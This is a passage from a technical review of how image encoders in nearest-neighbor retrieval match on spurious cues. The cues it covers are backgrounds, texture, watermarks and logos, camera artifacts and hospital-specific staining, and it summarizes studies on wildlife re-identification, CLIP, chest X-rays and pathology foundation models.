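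The rule doesn't get rid of the hole, though. Removing the whale from a humpback picture leaves a hole in the shape of its fluke, and that shape is legitimate evidence of identity. Some of MiewID's 72.1% may therefore come from the fluke's outline and not from the sea or sky behind it. The MiewID and MegaDescriptor results show that the two encoders respond to different things, but not that one depends more on the background.

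Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, dealt with the hole by painting over it. They used 371 test photographs of jaguars from the Brazilian Pantanal, with 31 known individuals in the full dataset. An image generator replaced each jaguar with vegetation, leaving a plausible scene with no animal in it. They then computed

$$\mathrm{BG/FG}=\frac{\text{retrieval score with the jaguar painted out}}{\text{retrieval score with the jaguar alone}}$$

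The retrieval score is mean average precision over the full ranking, with each jaguar weighted equally. A ratio above 1 means the encoder identified jaguars better from the scene than from their coats.

With a hole in place of the jaguar, DINOv3 had a ratio of 1.02, which suggests that the background was as informative as the animal. With the hole painted over, the ratio fell to 0.77. The ratio for MiewID-MSv2, a version of MiewID, fell from 0.85 to 0.52. The order of the encoders barely changed, so a test that leaves the hole can still rank them by how much they get from context. However, it overstates how much of that comes from the background.

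Of the 16 methods that Rueda-Toicen and colleagues tested without further training, three still had a ratio above 1 after the painting. The self-supervised model I-JEPA had the highest, at 1.17, and EfficientNetV2-M, which was trained on ImageNet, had a ratio of 1.03. MiewID-MSv2 uses the same kind of network as EfficientNetV2-M but was trained on wildlife, so its much lower ratio suggests that the difference comes from the training, not the architecture.

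They also computed the ratio for a larger set of 102 models. It averaged 0.40, and no other model reached 1. But most of those models had been trained further on jaguar pictures with the background removed, so the average is a poor guide to encoders in general. The study also covers only one species in one region, and unlike SSI, the ratio does not correct for chance.

### Can the encoder use the background, or does it?

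A high score with the animal removed shows that the pictures contain an identifying cue and that the encoder can detect it when little else is visible. It does not show that the cue determined which neighbors were retrieved for the full image. Among the tigers, MiewID succeeded 86.0% of the time with the tiger removed and 91.0% with the tiger alone, so either input was enough for most queries. Upadhyay and colleagues therefore warn against reading a high SSI as a failure of the model, and treat it as more worrying when CFR is low, as with the seals.

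The jaguar results show the same gap. DINOv3 scored 0.228 on scenes with the jaguar painted out, about three quarters of the 0.296 it scored on jaguars alone. But it scored 0.298 on full photographs, so adding the background barely raised its average score. The background therefore can't account for three quarters of DINOv3's success, although the average could hide some queries where the background raised the score and others where it lowered the score.

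A low score is easier to interpret. If an encoder can't identify a zebra once the zebra's surface is removed from the picture, the surroundings probably did not produce the match in the full picture. The main doubt is whether the encoder failed because the altered picture looked so unusual.

That doubt applies to every test with masks, and Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, measured how serious it can be. They searched for everyday objects in a memory of about 845,000 objects from ordinary photographs. In the query, they replaced everything except the object with gray and averaged the encoder's output only over the object's area. The ten encoders kept between 28% and 67% of their accuracy at finding an object of the same category. Only about a tenth of the ten nearest neighbors stayed the same; for example, a bench retrieved an airplane and a frisbee retrieved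 a cake.

When a query failed, its embedding had usually moved toward those of objects on plain backgrounds, and on average it ended up slightly closer to them than to its own category. The gray had affected the embedding as a background would, even though the encoder's output was averaged only over the object. A drop in accuracy can therefore come from adding the gray background as well as from removing the original one. The drop was largest for small objects, which kept about 20% of their full-image accuracy on average, compared with 80% for large ones.

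This problem should be smaller in Counterfactual Foreground Retrieval, where every picture in the memory has the same fill as the query, so the fill does not favor one stored picture over another. The fill may still disrupt the encoder, which could make both the 24.4% with the seal and the 39.1% without it too low. The exact gap between them is therefore uncertain.

To check whether the weak results on masked animals came from unfamiliarity with masked pictures, Upadhyay and colleagues trained versions of MegaDescriptor on a mixture of full and masked pictures. When three quarters of the training inputs were masked, the number of datasets they class as shortcut-driven fell from seven to three. They conclude that unfamiliarity explains only part of the weak results. In some of the datasets no longer classed as shortcut-driven, though, the encoder had become worse at using shortcuts without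 becoming good at recognizing the animal.

An encoder's training determines which inputs are unfamiliar to it. After Rueda-Toicen and colleagues trained MegaDescriptor on jaguar cutouts with a triplet loss, it scored 0.596 on cutouts but only 0.275 on full photographs of the same jaguars. Natural backgrounds were unfamiliar to this encoder, and they disrupted its nearest-neighbor matches even though the cutouts contained no backgrounds it could have learned to associate with individual jaguars.

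Putting the object and the background in conflict tests for reliance on the background more directly. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects from ImageNet onto backgrounds from pictures of other classes, and varied how closely the two classes were related. Every picture had a pasted object, so the pasting alone could not explain a difference between close and distant pairings. In all 35 models, accuracy fell as the two classes became less related, by about 9 to 19 percentage points from the closest pairings to the most distant.

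These models were mostly ordinary classifiers, not systems that vote among neighbors. Many retrieval systems would probably show a drop too, since their embeddings come from the same kinds of networks, but it could differ in size. Bersch and colleagues also found that six representative models gave the right label 13.3% of the time on average when shown only the backgrounds, with the objects painted out. Guessing uniformly among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

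For a single neighbor, the bicycle test is still the most informative. The designer can put the same object on a few other realistic backgrounds, search the same memory with each new image, and check whether the neighbor is still retrieved. If it disappears whenever the riverbank does, the match probably depended on the riverbank. A neighbor that is still retrieved after several such changes is much better evidence that the encoder matched the bird.

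### Habitat as legitimate evidence

In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) disagree with the idea that an encoder should ignore the background. They object to calling any regular pairing of object and background a spurious correlation, because this treats useful context as harmful. People use context too, which is why few would mistake a small yellowish object on a tennis court for an apple.

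To test this, Janouskova and colleagues cropped pictures to the object and compared the results with those for the full images. SigLIP2, an image-text model, labels a picture with the class whose text embedding is nearest. Cropping lowered its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 82.1% to 77.2%. On fungi, the accuracy of a similar model trained on biological pictures fell from 18.6% to 13.6%. Many fungi grow only in certain surroundings, so the forest floor can help to identify them, although the team notes that its program also had more trouble locating the fungi.

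The crop helped where backgrounds were misleading. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong, it raised a standard image network's accuracy from 10.4% to 30.0%. Janouskova and colleagues then used the crop's label when the model was confident enough in it and the full image's label otherwise. With SigLIP2, this gave 82.4% on ImageNet and 65.9% on ImageNet-A, both at least slightly better than the full image alone. The background therefore helps on some pictures and hurts on others, and a system can do better by classifying the crop and the full image separately, then choosing between the two labels.

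Some labels also describe the surroundings. In *The PanAf-SBR Dataset* (2026), a program recognized the behavior of wild great apes in camera-trap footage. Removing the background lowered its mean average precision from 49.7% to 28.1%. For a behavior such as climbing, a tree trunk is arguably part of what the label means.

*Animal Identification with Independent Foreground and Background Modeling* (Picek, Neumann and Matas, 2024) makes the most detailed case for using the background, with lynx as the example. The researchers point out that a lynx tends to stay in one area, so a camera's location makes some individuals more likely than others. Picek also worked on Counterfactual Foreground Retrieval, so the disagreement is more about how a system should use habitat than about whether habitat is informative.

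Picek and colleagues trained networks on camera-trap pictures of 103 lynx taken before 2020 and tested them on later pictures. They scored pictures from new locations separately, counting a location as new if no training picture showed that lynx there.

| What the network used | Accuracy overall | Accuracy at new locations |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 49.7% | 13.9% |
| Background only | 27.1% | 3.5% |
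| Lynx only | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Lynx, with the location written into the picture | 52.1% | 11.0% |
| Lynx only, with better-calibrated confidence | 52.5% | 19.1% |
| The same, combined with a separate location estimate | 60.9% | 19.6% |

Given only the background, the network was right about a quarter of the time, but it was nearly always wrong when a lynx had moved. Removing the background barely reduced overall accuracy and improved accuracy at new locations.

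The separate location estimate works by Bayes' rule. The network judges how well the animal's appearance fits each individual k, and the program multiplies that by how likely the individual is to be near the camera:

$$p(k\mid\text{appearance},\,\ell)\;\propto\;p(\text{appearance}\mid k)\;e^{-\alpha\lVert L_k-\ell\rVert}$$

Here $\ell$ is the camera's location, $L_k$ is the last known location of individual k, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance. Adding this estimate raised accuracy by 8.4 points overall without lowering it at new locations. Even when the program inferred the location from the picture's background, accuracy was 57.1%.

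Writing the location into the picture gave the network similar information, but accuracy at new locations fell from 16.3% to 11.0%. The network could learn to use the writing to identify a lynx, and so match a lynx in a new place to one that already lived there. With the separate estimate, the program adjusts the location's influence by a known rule, so moving a short distance only slightly lowers a lynx's probability of being matched to itself.

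A plain neighbor search does not treat the background separately in this way. If the system showed a lynx from the same clearing with a note that lynx A often passes this camera, the background would be legitimate evidence. But when it presents the same picture as an animal that looks like the query, a ranger cannot tell that the match came from the clearing. The risk is greatest when a lynx turns up somewhere new. Those sightings are often what conservationists most want to know about, and even the best of these systems identified fewer than one in five of them correctly.

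## Neighbors that match on texture, watermarks or printed text

A mask can show whether an encoder depends on the background, because the object and the background occupy different parts of a picture. It cannot separate an object's shape from its surface, which occupy the same part, so researchers instead make pictures in which the shape matches one class and the surface matches another.

### Cats with elephant skin

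Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the best-known set. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and image networks then assigned each image to one of 16 everyday categories. The score, called shape bias, is

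$$\frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}}+n_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $n_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of answers that name the category of the shape and $n_{\text{texture}}$ is the number that name the category of the texture. Other answers do not count. People scored 95.9%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 22.1%. The researchers then trained the same network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the style of random paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the label. Its score rose to 81%, so the preference for texture depended heavily on the training pictures.

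These scores describe the labels a classifier assigns, whereas a neighbor search compares embeddings. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, compared embeddings directly. They measured a conflict image's cosine similarity to two other images, one with the same outline but a different texture, and one with the same texture but a different outline. With ResNet-50, the image with the same outline was closer in only 2% of comparisons. Euclidean distance gave very similar results.

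Much of this effect came from how the images were made. Style transfer spreads the elephant skin over the whole picture, so two images with the same texture also share a background. When Tartaglini and colleagues made the background white, every encoder favored shape more than before. ResNet-50 then favored the same outline slightly, CLIP favored it 70% to 80% of the time, and a self-supervised ResNet-50 favored it nearly always. An untrained network also strongly favored the outline, so the encoders might have just been matching overlapping pixels. But the encoders still favored shape more often than chance when the objects were in random positions.

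This test resembles a neighbor search with only two candidates, each matching the query exactly on one cue. In a memory of ordinary photographs, no other cat has exactly the query's outline, but many elephants have skin much like the query's. A real search may therefore return more texture matches than the white-background results suggest.

Other researchers have questioned the original score. In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022), masking the background raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.4% to 66.3%, and shrinking the object to half its size as well raised it to 87.7%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out that the repainted surfaces also carry color and pieces of outline, so an answer counted as "texture" may have another cause.

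Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that the score doesn't show how often a network recognizes either cue. A network that names the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% scores the same as one that names them 80% and 20% of the time. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose only among the test's categories, as the score requires, they named the shape's category for 20% of the conflict images and the texture's for 30%, so the score ignored about half of their answers. When the networks could choose among all their labels, the figures fell to 4% and 21%.

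There is little direct evidence about which neighbors such images retrieve, especially with current encoders. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) reports a neighbor search on conflict images, after splitting the network's representation into a part for content and a part for style. Searches on the content part returned neighbors from the query's shape category, and searches on the style part returned neighbors from its texture category. However, neighbors from the content part also matched the texture category very often, partly because the texture categories were broad. An ordinary search uses the whole embedding, and these results don't show whether shape or texture would determine the neighbors in that case.

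*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests CLIP and DINOv2 embeddings on shapes and textures, but it too scores choices among a few pictures. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training modeled on human visual development makes networks rely on shape. Texture's effect on the neighbors therefore probably varies among current encoders, so a designer would have to measure it.

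### The horse watermark

A watermark is easier to study than texture because it occupies its own small part of the picture. The classic case comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier built on Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarizes the statistics of many small patches. The classifier was very accurate on horses, but it relied mainly on a source tag in the corner of about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out the tag considerably lowered its "horse" score, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the label from "car" to "horse". A neural network adapted to the same photographs relied on the horse and rider instead, and removing the tag hardly affected it.

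The tags were there because the organizers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither the organizers nor the competition's participants noticed for many years. The test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so test accuracy did not reveal the problem.

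Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find the problem. LRP starts from the classifier's score for a label and works backward through the layers, dividing the score at each step among the inputs that contributed to it, until every pixel has a share. In many of the horse pictures, the tag's pixels had the largest shares. The researchers then grouped maps of these shares by similarity and found four ways the classifier recognized horses. Two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide pictures. A third relied on the horse and rider, and the fourth on hurdles and other riding equipment.

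This finding about a classifier does not show that tagged horses would be each other's nearest neighbors. Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*, provide slightly more relevant evidence from a model that scores a picture by its distance from a central point. They trained it to place ImageNet pictures near that point and horses far from it. In some horse pictures the watermark accounted for most of the distance, and in others bars and fences did. A learned distance can therefore depend on a watermark, although this model does not compare a picture with stored examples.

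ImageNet also has Chinese-character watermarks on some pictures of cartons. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how the network VGG-16 used them to recognize the class. Carton pictures often have a web address or a date in the bottom right corner as well, but the network probably did not learn to use those, because the usual preparation crops each picture to its center.

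Watermarks are only one kind of spurious feature. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 322 spurious features in 233 of them. Many of their examples are objects, such as a bird feeder that classifiers label "hummingbird" even with no bird in the picture.

### How BiLRP splits a similarity

LRP explains a classifier's score for one picture, but a neighbor search depends on the similarity between two. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) therefore extends LRP to pairs of pictures. Its method, BiLRP, divides the similarity among pairs of regions, one from each picture.

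The idea is simplest for a linear encoder, which multiplies a picture's features $x$ by a matrix $W$. The dot product of two embeddings is then

$$\langle Wx,\,Wx'\rangle=\sum_{i,i'}\langle W_i,\,W_{i'}\rangle\,x_i\,x'_{i'}$$

where $x_i$ is the amount of feature $i$ in the first picture and $x'_{i'}$ is the amount of feature $i'$ in the second. $W_i$ is column $i$ of the matrix, which is what one unit of feature $i$ adds to the embedding. Each term in the sum belongs to one pair of features.

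Suppose the only features are "truck" and "logo". One unit of truck adds (1, 0) to the embedding, and one unit of logo adds (1, 2). Picture A contains two units of truck and one of logo, so its embedding is (3, 2). Picture B contains one unit of each, so its embedding is (2, 2). Their dot product is 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10, which the formula splits as follows.

| | Truck in B | Logo in B |
|---|---|---|
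| Truck in A | 2 | 2 |
| Logo in A | 1 | 5 |

Half of the similarity comes from the pair of logos and only a fifth from the pair of trucks, although both pictures show a truck. Without the logo in B, the similarity would fall from 10 to 3. The truck-logo pairs in the table also contribute, even though trucks and logos look nothing alike, because both raise the first number of the embedding. Using cosine similarity would not change the shares, because it divides all four entries by the same amount.

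A deep network is not linear, so BiLRP uses LRP to work out how much each region contributes to each number in the embedding. It then multiplies the contributions from the two pictures and adds up the products:

$$R_{ii'}=\sum_k R_i^{(k)}(x)\;R_{i'}^{(k)}(x')$$

Here $R_i^{(k)}(x)$ is the part of the embedding's k-th number that LRP assigns to region $i$ of the first picture, and $R_{ii'}$ is the contribution of the pair of regions $i$ and $i'$. In the example, the logo contributes 1 to the first number and 2 to the second in both pictures, so the pair of logos contributes 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. Eberle and colleagues proved that the contributions add up exactly to the similarity if the network uses a common, simple kind of unit and has no constant terms. In other networks, the total may differ slightly from the similarity.

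BiLRP was first tested on a network trained to count the matching digits in two sequences of six, a task for which the right explanation is known. It recovered the matching pairs more accurately than three simpler methods. It then gave some surprising results on VGG-16's comparisons of real pictures. The similarity between two photographs, each showing a large animal, came from a small white calf in one of them. Two video frames of a soccer player taking a corner kick were similar partly because of the corner flag. For scanned pages from old astronomy books, part of the similarity came from the borders of the tables, and the network did not tell the different digits apart.

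BiLRP shows which parts of two images make them similar, but not which property of those parts matters. If two cat images match, it can highlight the cats but can't show whether their fur or their outlines made the images similar. It also explains one pair at a time, so a few striking examples aren't enough to determine how common such matches are.

### Chest X-rays with printed annotations

Kauffmann and colleagues applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained further on radiology images and their captions. The numbers here come from their 2024 preprint. The work has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work.

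Kauffmann and colleagues combined chest X-rays from two sources, a practice that often creates spurious features. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 2,597 images from before the pandemic, all without COVID-19. A public collection on GitHub supplied 342 images with COVID-19 and 193 without. For pairs of COVID-positive images, BiLRP traced the similarity to printed annotations that appeared on both images rather than to the lungs. The encoder was right to match these images, but it did so using the wrong feature.

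On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, images clustered more by source than by diagnosis. According to BIFOLD's summary, PubMedCLIP inherited its sensitivity to text from the original CLIP.

The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the embeddings. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and negative images, was 88.6%. This hid a large difference between the sources:

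| Test images | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Both sources | 88.6% | 14% |
| GitHub | 75.2% | 40% |
| NIH | 100% | 0% |

The test set had 70 positive images, all from GitHub, and 70 negative ones, 45 from the NIH and 25 from GitHub. A rule that labeled every GitHub image positive and every NIH image negative would reach a balanced accuracy of 82.1% without using any information about the lungs. The classifier did only 6.5 points better. All of its false positives, about ten, were among the 25 negative GitHub images. That is a false positive rate of 40% on GitHub, though the exact rate is uncertain with so few images.

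NIH images usually had an annotation in the upper right corner, and LRP suggests that the classifier used it as evidence against COVID-19. Negative images from GitHub had different annotations, which may be why the classifier often mislabeled them as positive.

Kauffmann and colleagues did not test a neighbor vote, but their classifier is related to one. They write its score for a new image $x$ as

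$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,k(x,x_i)+\theta$$

where $k(x,x_i)$ is the similarity between the new image and training image $i$, $\alpha_i$ is a weight that the classifier learns for that image, and $\theta$ is a constant. The score is in effect a weighted vote among training images. A neighbor search uses the same similarities but learns no such weights, so an X-ray from a COVID-negative patient with the "wrong" kind of annotation could easily retrieve positive neighbors.

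### A logo in the corner

The original CLIP also matches on text. Kauffmann and colleagues examined the eight ImageNet truck classes and found that CLIP matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly because both had the same kind of printed logo in the lower left corner. The logo was a copyright tag unrelated to the vehicle.

They then added a similar logo to all 400 test pictures, so the logo no longer indicated a garbage truck. The table shows how often linear classifiers on four encoders gave the right label.

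| Encoder | Original pictures | Logo on every picture |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Network trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% |

CLIP's loss of 4.5 percentage points amounts to 18 pictures. The errors are more informative, because 55.1% of them were other trucks that the classifier labeled "garbage truck", compared with less than 15% for the other encoders. Since the researchers changed only the logo, this pattern is good evidence that the logo caused the errors. The drop also disappeared after they removed some text-sensitive features from CLIP.

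The linear classifier still labeled most of the trucks correctly, but the logo could affect a neighbor vote more. When Kauffmann and colleagues mapped CLIP's embeddings of the pictures with and without the added logo, the two sets formed separate clusters. The logo made little difference in the maps for the other three encoders. With CLIP, a truck with a logo would probably retrieve other pictures with logos. If garbage trucks were the only stored trucks with logos, a fire engine with one might well retrieve garbage trucks.

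SimCLR and Barlow Twins matched the same photographs by the truck itself. Kauffmann and colleagues suggest that these encoders did not use the logo because it was far from the center. So a designer who tried several encoders on the same memory could get a spurious match from one and a good match from another.

### People holding fish

SimCLR and Barlow Twins did worse on ImageNet's 16 fish classes, some of which contain many photographs of anglers with their catch. The similarity of two such photographs came mostly from the people, as with CLIP's matches on faces, but SimCLR and Barlow Twins responded more to the body than to the face.

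To measure the effect on accuracy, Kauffmann and colleagues selected the test pictures that contained people and reweighted them so that no class dominated. Accuracy fell from 83.1% on all the fish pictures to 75.6% on this subset with Barlow Twins, and from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR. They take both drops as evidence that the people misled the classifiers.

SimCLR's accuracy was also low on pictures without people, at 78.4%, so something other than the people, such as a different mix of classes, may explain its drop. Barlow Twins reached 81.1% without people, so the people do seem to have affected its accuracy. CLIP was slightly more accurate with people (83.8%) than without (82.5%), even though its similarities came from faces. An encoder can evidently match pictures on the wrong feature while its embeddings still contain enough information about the fish for a linear classifier to use.

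The pattern of errors supports the researchers' explanation better than the averages do. In more than 70% of the errors with SimCLR and Barlow Twins on pictures with people, the classifier put the fish into one of the six classes where people appear most often, such as tench and sturgeon. The share was 55.4% for the network trained with labels, which responded mainly to the fish. The queries most at risk of this error are therefore photographs of people with a fish that people seldom pose with.

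## Neighbors that match on how the image was captured

Some spurious matches come from features that are much harder to see than a shared riverbank, logo or angler. Cameras, scanners, chemical stains and file formats all leave capture artifacts, which are traces in the pixels that come from how the picture was made rather than what it shows. If an encoder responds to these artifacts, two pictures can become neighbors because the same kind of device produced them.

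To detect these matches, researchers photograph one scene with different devices, or count how many of a query's neighbors come from the same device or hospital. Covering the background does not reveal the matches, because capture artifacts also affect the object's pixels.

### Color fringes that reveal a patch's position

Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, came across an early case while training an encoder without labels. They cut two small square patches from the same photograph and trained a network to predict which of eight positions around the first patch the second came from. They expected the network to learn about objects from this task, because placing a cat's ear relative to its face is easier if you can recognize a cat.

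In "Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction", Doersch et al. trained a network to predict the relative position of two patches from the same photograph. A line or texture that continues from one patch into the other can reveal their relative position, so they left a gap of half a patch's width and shifted each patch at random by up to seven pixels. Some patches still had nearest neighbors from the same position in other photographs, regardless of what the patches showed.

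The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens bends different colors of light by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks one color, usually green, toward the center of the picture. This leaves thin green and magenta fringes that vary with distance and direction from the center. A network that detects the fringes can locate each patch in the picture and work out the relative position of the two patches without recognizing anything in them.

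To check this, Doersch and colleagues trained a network to predict a patch's coordinates directly. It did poorly overall, but on the best tenth of images its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the center. Part of that advantage comes from picking the best tenth. A fairer comparison is with the best tenth after the researchers removed the fringes' color from every pixel, which raised the error to 0.321. The fringes therefore helped the network locate patches in at least some photographs.

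To remove the color, they treated each pixel's red, green and blue values as a vector $x$ and computed

$$x' = x-\frac{x\cdot a}{a\cdot a}\,a,\qquad a=(-1,\,2,\,-1)$$

where $a$ is the direction in which colors change from magenta to green. A slightly green pixel with the values (100, 130, 100), for example, becomes the neutral gray (110, 110, 110). This is the same operation as removing a spurious direction from an embedding, but here the direction is known in advance. The change is almost invisible to a person.

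### Traces of processing and cameras in 47 encoders

Chromatic aberration was unusually useful in that experiment because the training task was about position. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether encoders with more typical training also respond to capture artifacts. They examined 24 image-text models, 12 self-supervised models and 11 encoders trained with labels, without training them further. For each encoder, they fitted a linear classifier to predict from the embedding alone how a picture had been taken or processed.

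To study processing, they altered pictures from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs. They used six JPEG compression settings, three for sharpening, three for resizing, and four for interpolation, the method of filling in pixels when a picture is resized. Many of these changes are too subtle for people to notice. On ImageNet, image-text models could identify the compression, sharpening and resizing settings with over 80% accuracy, compared with 17% by chance for compression and 33% for the other two. Interpolation was the hardest to identify, but the best encoders still scored well above the chance level of 25%. Self-supervised models generally did worst.

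Cameras are harder to study because people use different cameras for different subjects. A classifier that seems to recognize a long lens may only be recognizing a bird. Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 Flickr photographs with their recorded camera settings, then covered the central 95% of each one, leaving only the border. With that much covered, the encoders could no longer recognize ImageNet objects. The researchers also put each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set, never both, so the classifier could not rely on a photographer's style.

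Every image-text model identified the camera's manufacturer from the borders alone more than 20% of the time, and some exceeded 30%. With nine manufacturers, chance is 11.1%. No self-supervised model exceeded 30%, although some were the best at predicting other camera settings. Accuracy was higher on whole pictures, probably because the subject also helps to predict the camera.

A linear classifier can detect information that takes up very little of an embedding, so these results do not show that the camera affects which pictures are neighbors. Ramos and colleagues therefore also counted neighbors, using whole Flickr pictures. The table shows how often a neighbor came from the same type of camera as the query (smartphone or conventional).

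| Encoder | Training | 10 neighbors | 25 neighbors | 50 neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Image-text | 70.0% | 69.1% | 67.6% |
| SigLIP | Image-text | 59.0% | 57.5% | 56.4% |
| MoCo v3 | Self-supervised | 58.3% | 56.3% | 54.8% |
| ConvNeXt | Labels | 57.1% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 54.1% | 53.7% | 53.0% |
| ViT | Labels | 53.1% | 53.0% | 52.4% |

Ramos and colleagues do not report a chance level for these figures. It would be 50% if the two camera types were equally common, and higher otherwise. It is probably not much above 50%, because the lowest figure in the table is 52.4% and an encoder is unlikely to place pictures from the same type of camera farther apart than average. If so, about two more of CLIP's ten closest neighbors share the query's camera type than expected by chance, while DINOv2 is barely affected.

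Capture artifacts may not explain all of CLIP's excess. People may photograph meals more often with phones and birds more often with conventional cameras, so an encoder that matched only on subject could also score above chance.

The differences between encoders probably come from their training. Self-supervised training changes colors and blurs images, which disrupts many capture artifacts, whereas most image-text training alters images very little. Ramos and colleagues tested this by training a CLIP-style model with and without random color changes, grayscale conversion and blurring. These alterations made a classifier much worse at identifying how an image had been processed, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on its ability to identify the camera. Alterations can't fully explain the differences, because SigLIP also trains without heavy alterations, yet its embeddings contain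 less information about JPEG compression than those of some other image-text models.

### The same scene photographed with two cameras

To separate the effect of the camera from that of the subject, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They kept the angle and conditions the same and turned off the flash. They then used each photograph as a query, and the encoder had to find the other picture of the same scene among pictures of other scenes.

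The search had two versions. In the easier version, the pictures of other scenes came from the other type of camera, like the correct answer. In the harder version, they came from the same type of camera as the query, so only the correct picture came from a different type. Every encoder did worse in the harder version. An encoder that was nearly perfect in the easier version could fall below 85% in the harder one, and the drop was largest for image-text models.

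This is stronger evidence than the neighbor counts, since the query and the correct answer stayed the same. For some queries, a picture of a different scene taken with the same type of camera was closer to the query than a nearly identical picture of the right scene. The test does not show which artifact was responsible. Most of the phones dated from 2018 or later and the other cameras from 2014 or earlier, so the two types differed in lens, sensor and built-in processing at once.

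Finding another picture of the same scene is also unusually easy. A classifier's memory seldom contains the query's exact scene, so the correct neighbors are usually less similar to the query than they were here, and a shared camera could then have more effect on the ranking. Ramos and colleagues found that compression can change the result of a neighbor vote on ImageNet when it is associated with the wrong classes in the memory.

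Sensitivity to these traces can also be useful when the label is "real" or "generated", because a trace of how the picture was made is then good evidence. Other researchers have used CLIP with a neighbor vote to detect AI-generated pictures, and Ramos and colleagues suspect that this works because of the same sensitivity.

### Five cancers from five medical centers

In medicine, the device that captures an image often depends on the institution. To examine a tumor, a laboratory cuts a thin slice of tissue, stains it to make the cells visible, and scans the glass slide. The resulting image is so large that programs usually cut it into patches. Laboratories use different stains, procedures and scanners, so patches from the same laboratory can look alike even when they show different diseases.

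de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how much this affects neighbors. They took tissue from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection, and chose five cancers (breast, colon, liver, lung and stomach) and five medical centers. Not every center had supplied every cancer, which left 20 combinations. For each, they selected ten slides at random and took ten patches from each slide, giving 2,000 patches.

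They then found the 50 nearest neighbors of each patch by cosine similarity, using publicly available pathology encoders. Their score, the robustness index, is

$$R=\frac{\sum_i T_i}{\sum_i H_i}$$

where $T_i$ is the number of patch $i$'s neighbors that have the same cancer type as the patch, and $H_i$ is the number that come from the same center. A neighbor that shares both counts in both.

Suppose a patch has ten neighbors. Four share both its cancer type and its center, two share only the cancer type, three share only the center, and one shares neither. Six neighbors have the same cancer type and seven come from the same center, so the index for this patch is 6/7, or 0.86. The full index sums each count over all patches before dividing.

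Phikon-v2 had the lowest index, at 0.74, and its predecessor Phikon scored 0.84. UNI scored 0.88, while its successor UNI2-h and Virchow both scored 0.93. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, meaning its neighbors shared the query's cancer type more often than the query's center. For all the others, neighbors shared the center more often, out to about the 200th neighbor.

An index below 1 shows that neighbors often come from the same center, but not that these neighbors cause wrong answers. de Jong and colleagues therefore looked at patches that a neighbor vote had mislabeled, and at the neighbors that had voted for the wrong label. They used only breast and colon cancer, the two types that all five centers had supplied. If the center had no influence, about 20% of these misleading neighbors would come from the same center as the mislabeled patch. With Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest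 ones did, and the share was above 20% for every encoder.

When Phikon-v2 labels colon tissue as breast, the closest breast patches behind the error almost always come from the center that supplied the colon tissue. A pathologist who saw these patches might look for a shared feature in the cells, but the patches more likely match because of how the laboratory prepared and scanned the tissue.

de Jong and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the embeddings. With Phikon-v2, these identified the center with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. With Virchow2, the figures were 95.7% and 78.6%. Encoders that were better for predicting the center also tended to be better for predicting the cancer, which makes it uncertain how much of the accuracy on cancer would carry over to a new center. Recognizing the center can help directly in this dataset, because some centers supplied only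 three of the five cancers.

As explained earlier, a linear classifier could ignore the center, but these classifiers may not have done so. The linear classifier was also more likely to misclassify patches that the neighbor vote often got wrong because of the center. This evidence is only suggestive, because a patch with little recognizable tissue would be difficult for both methods.

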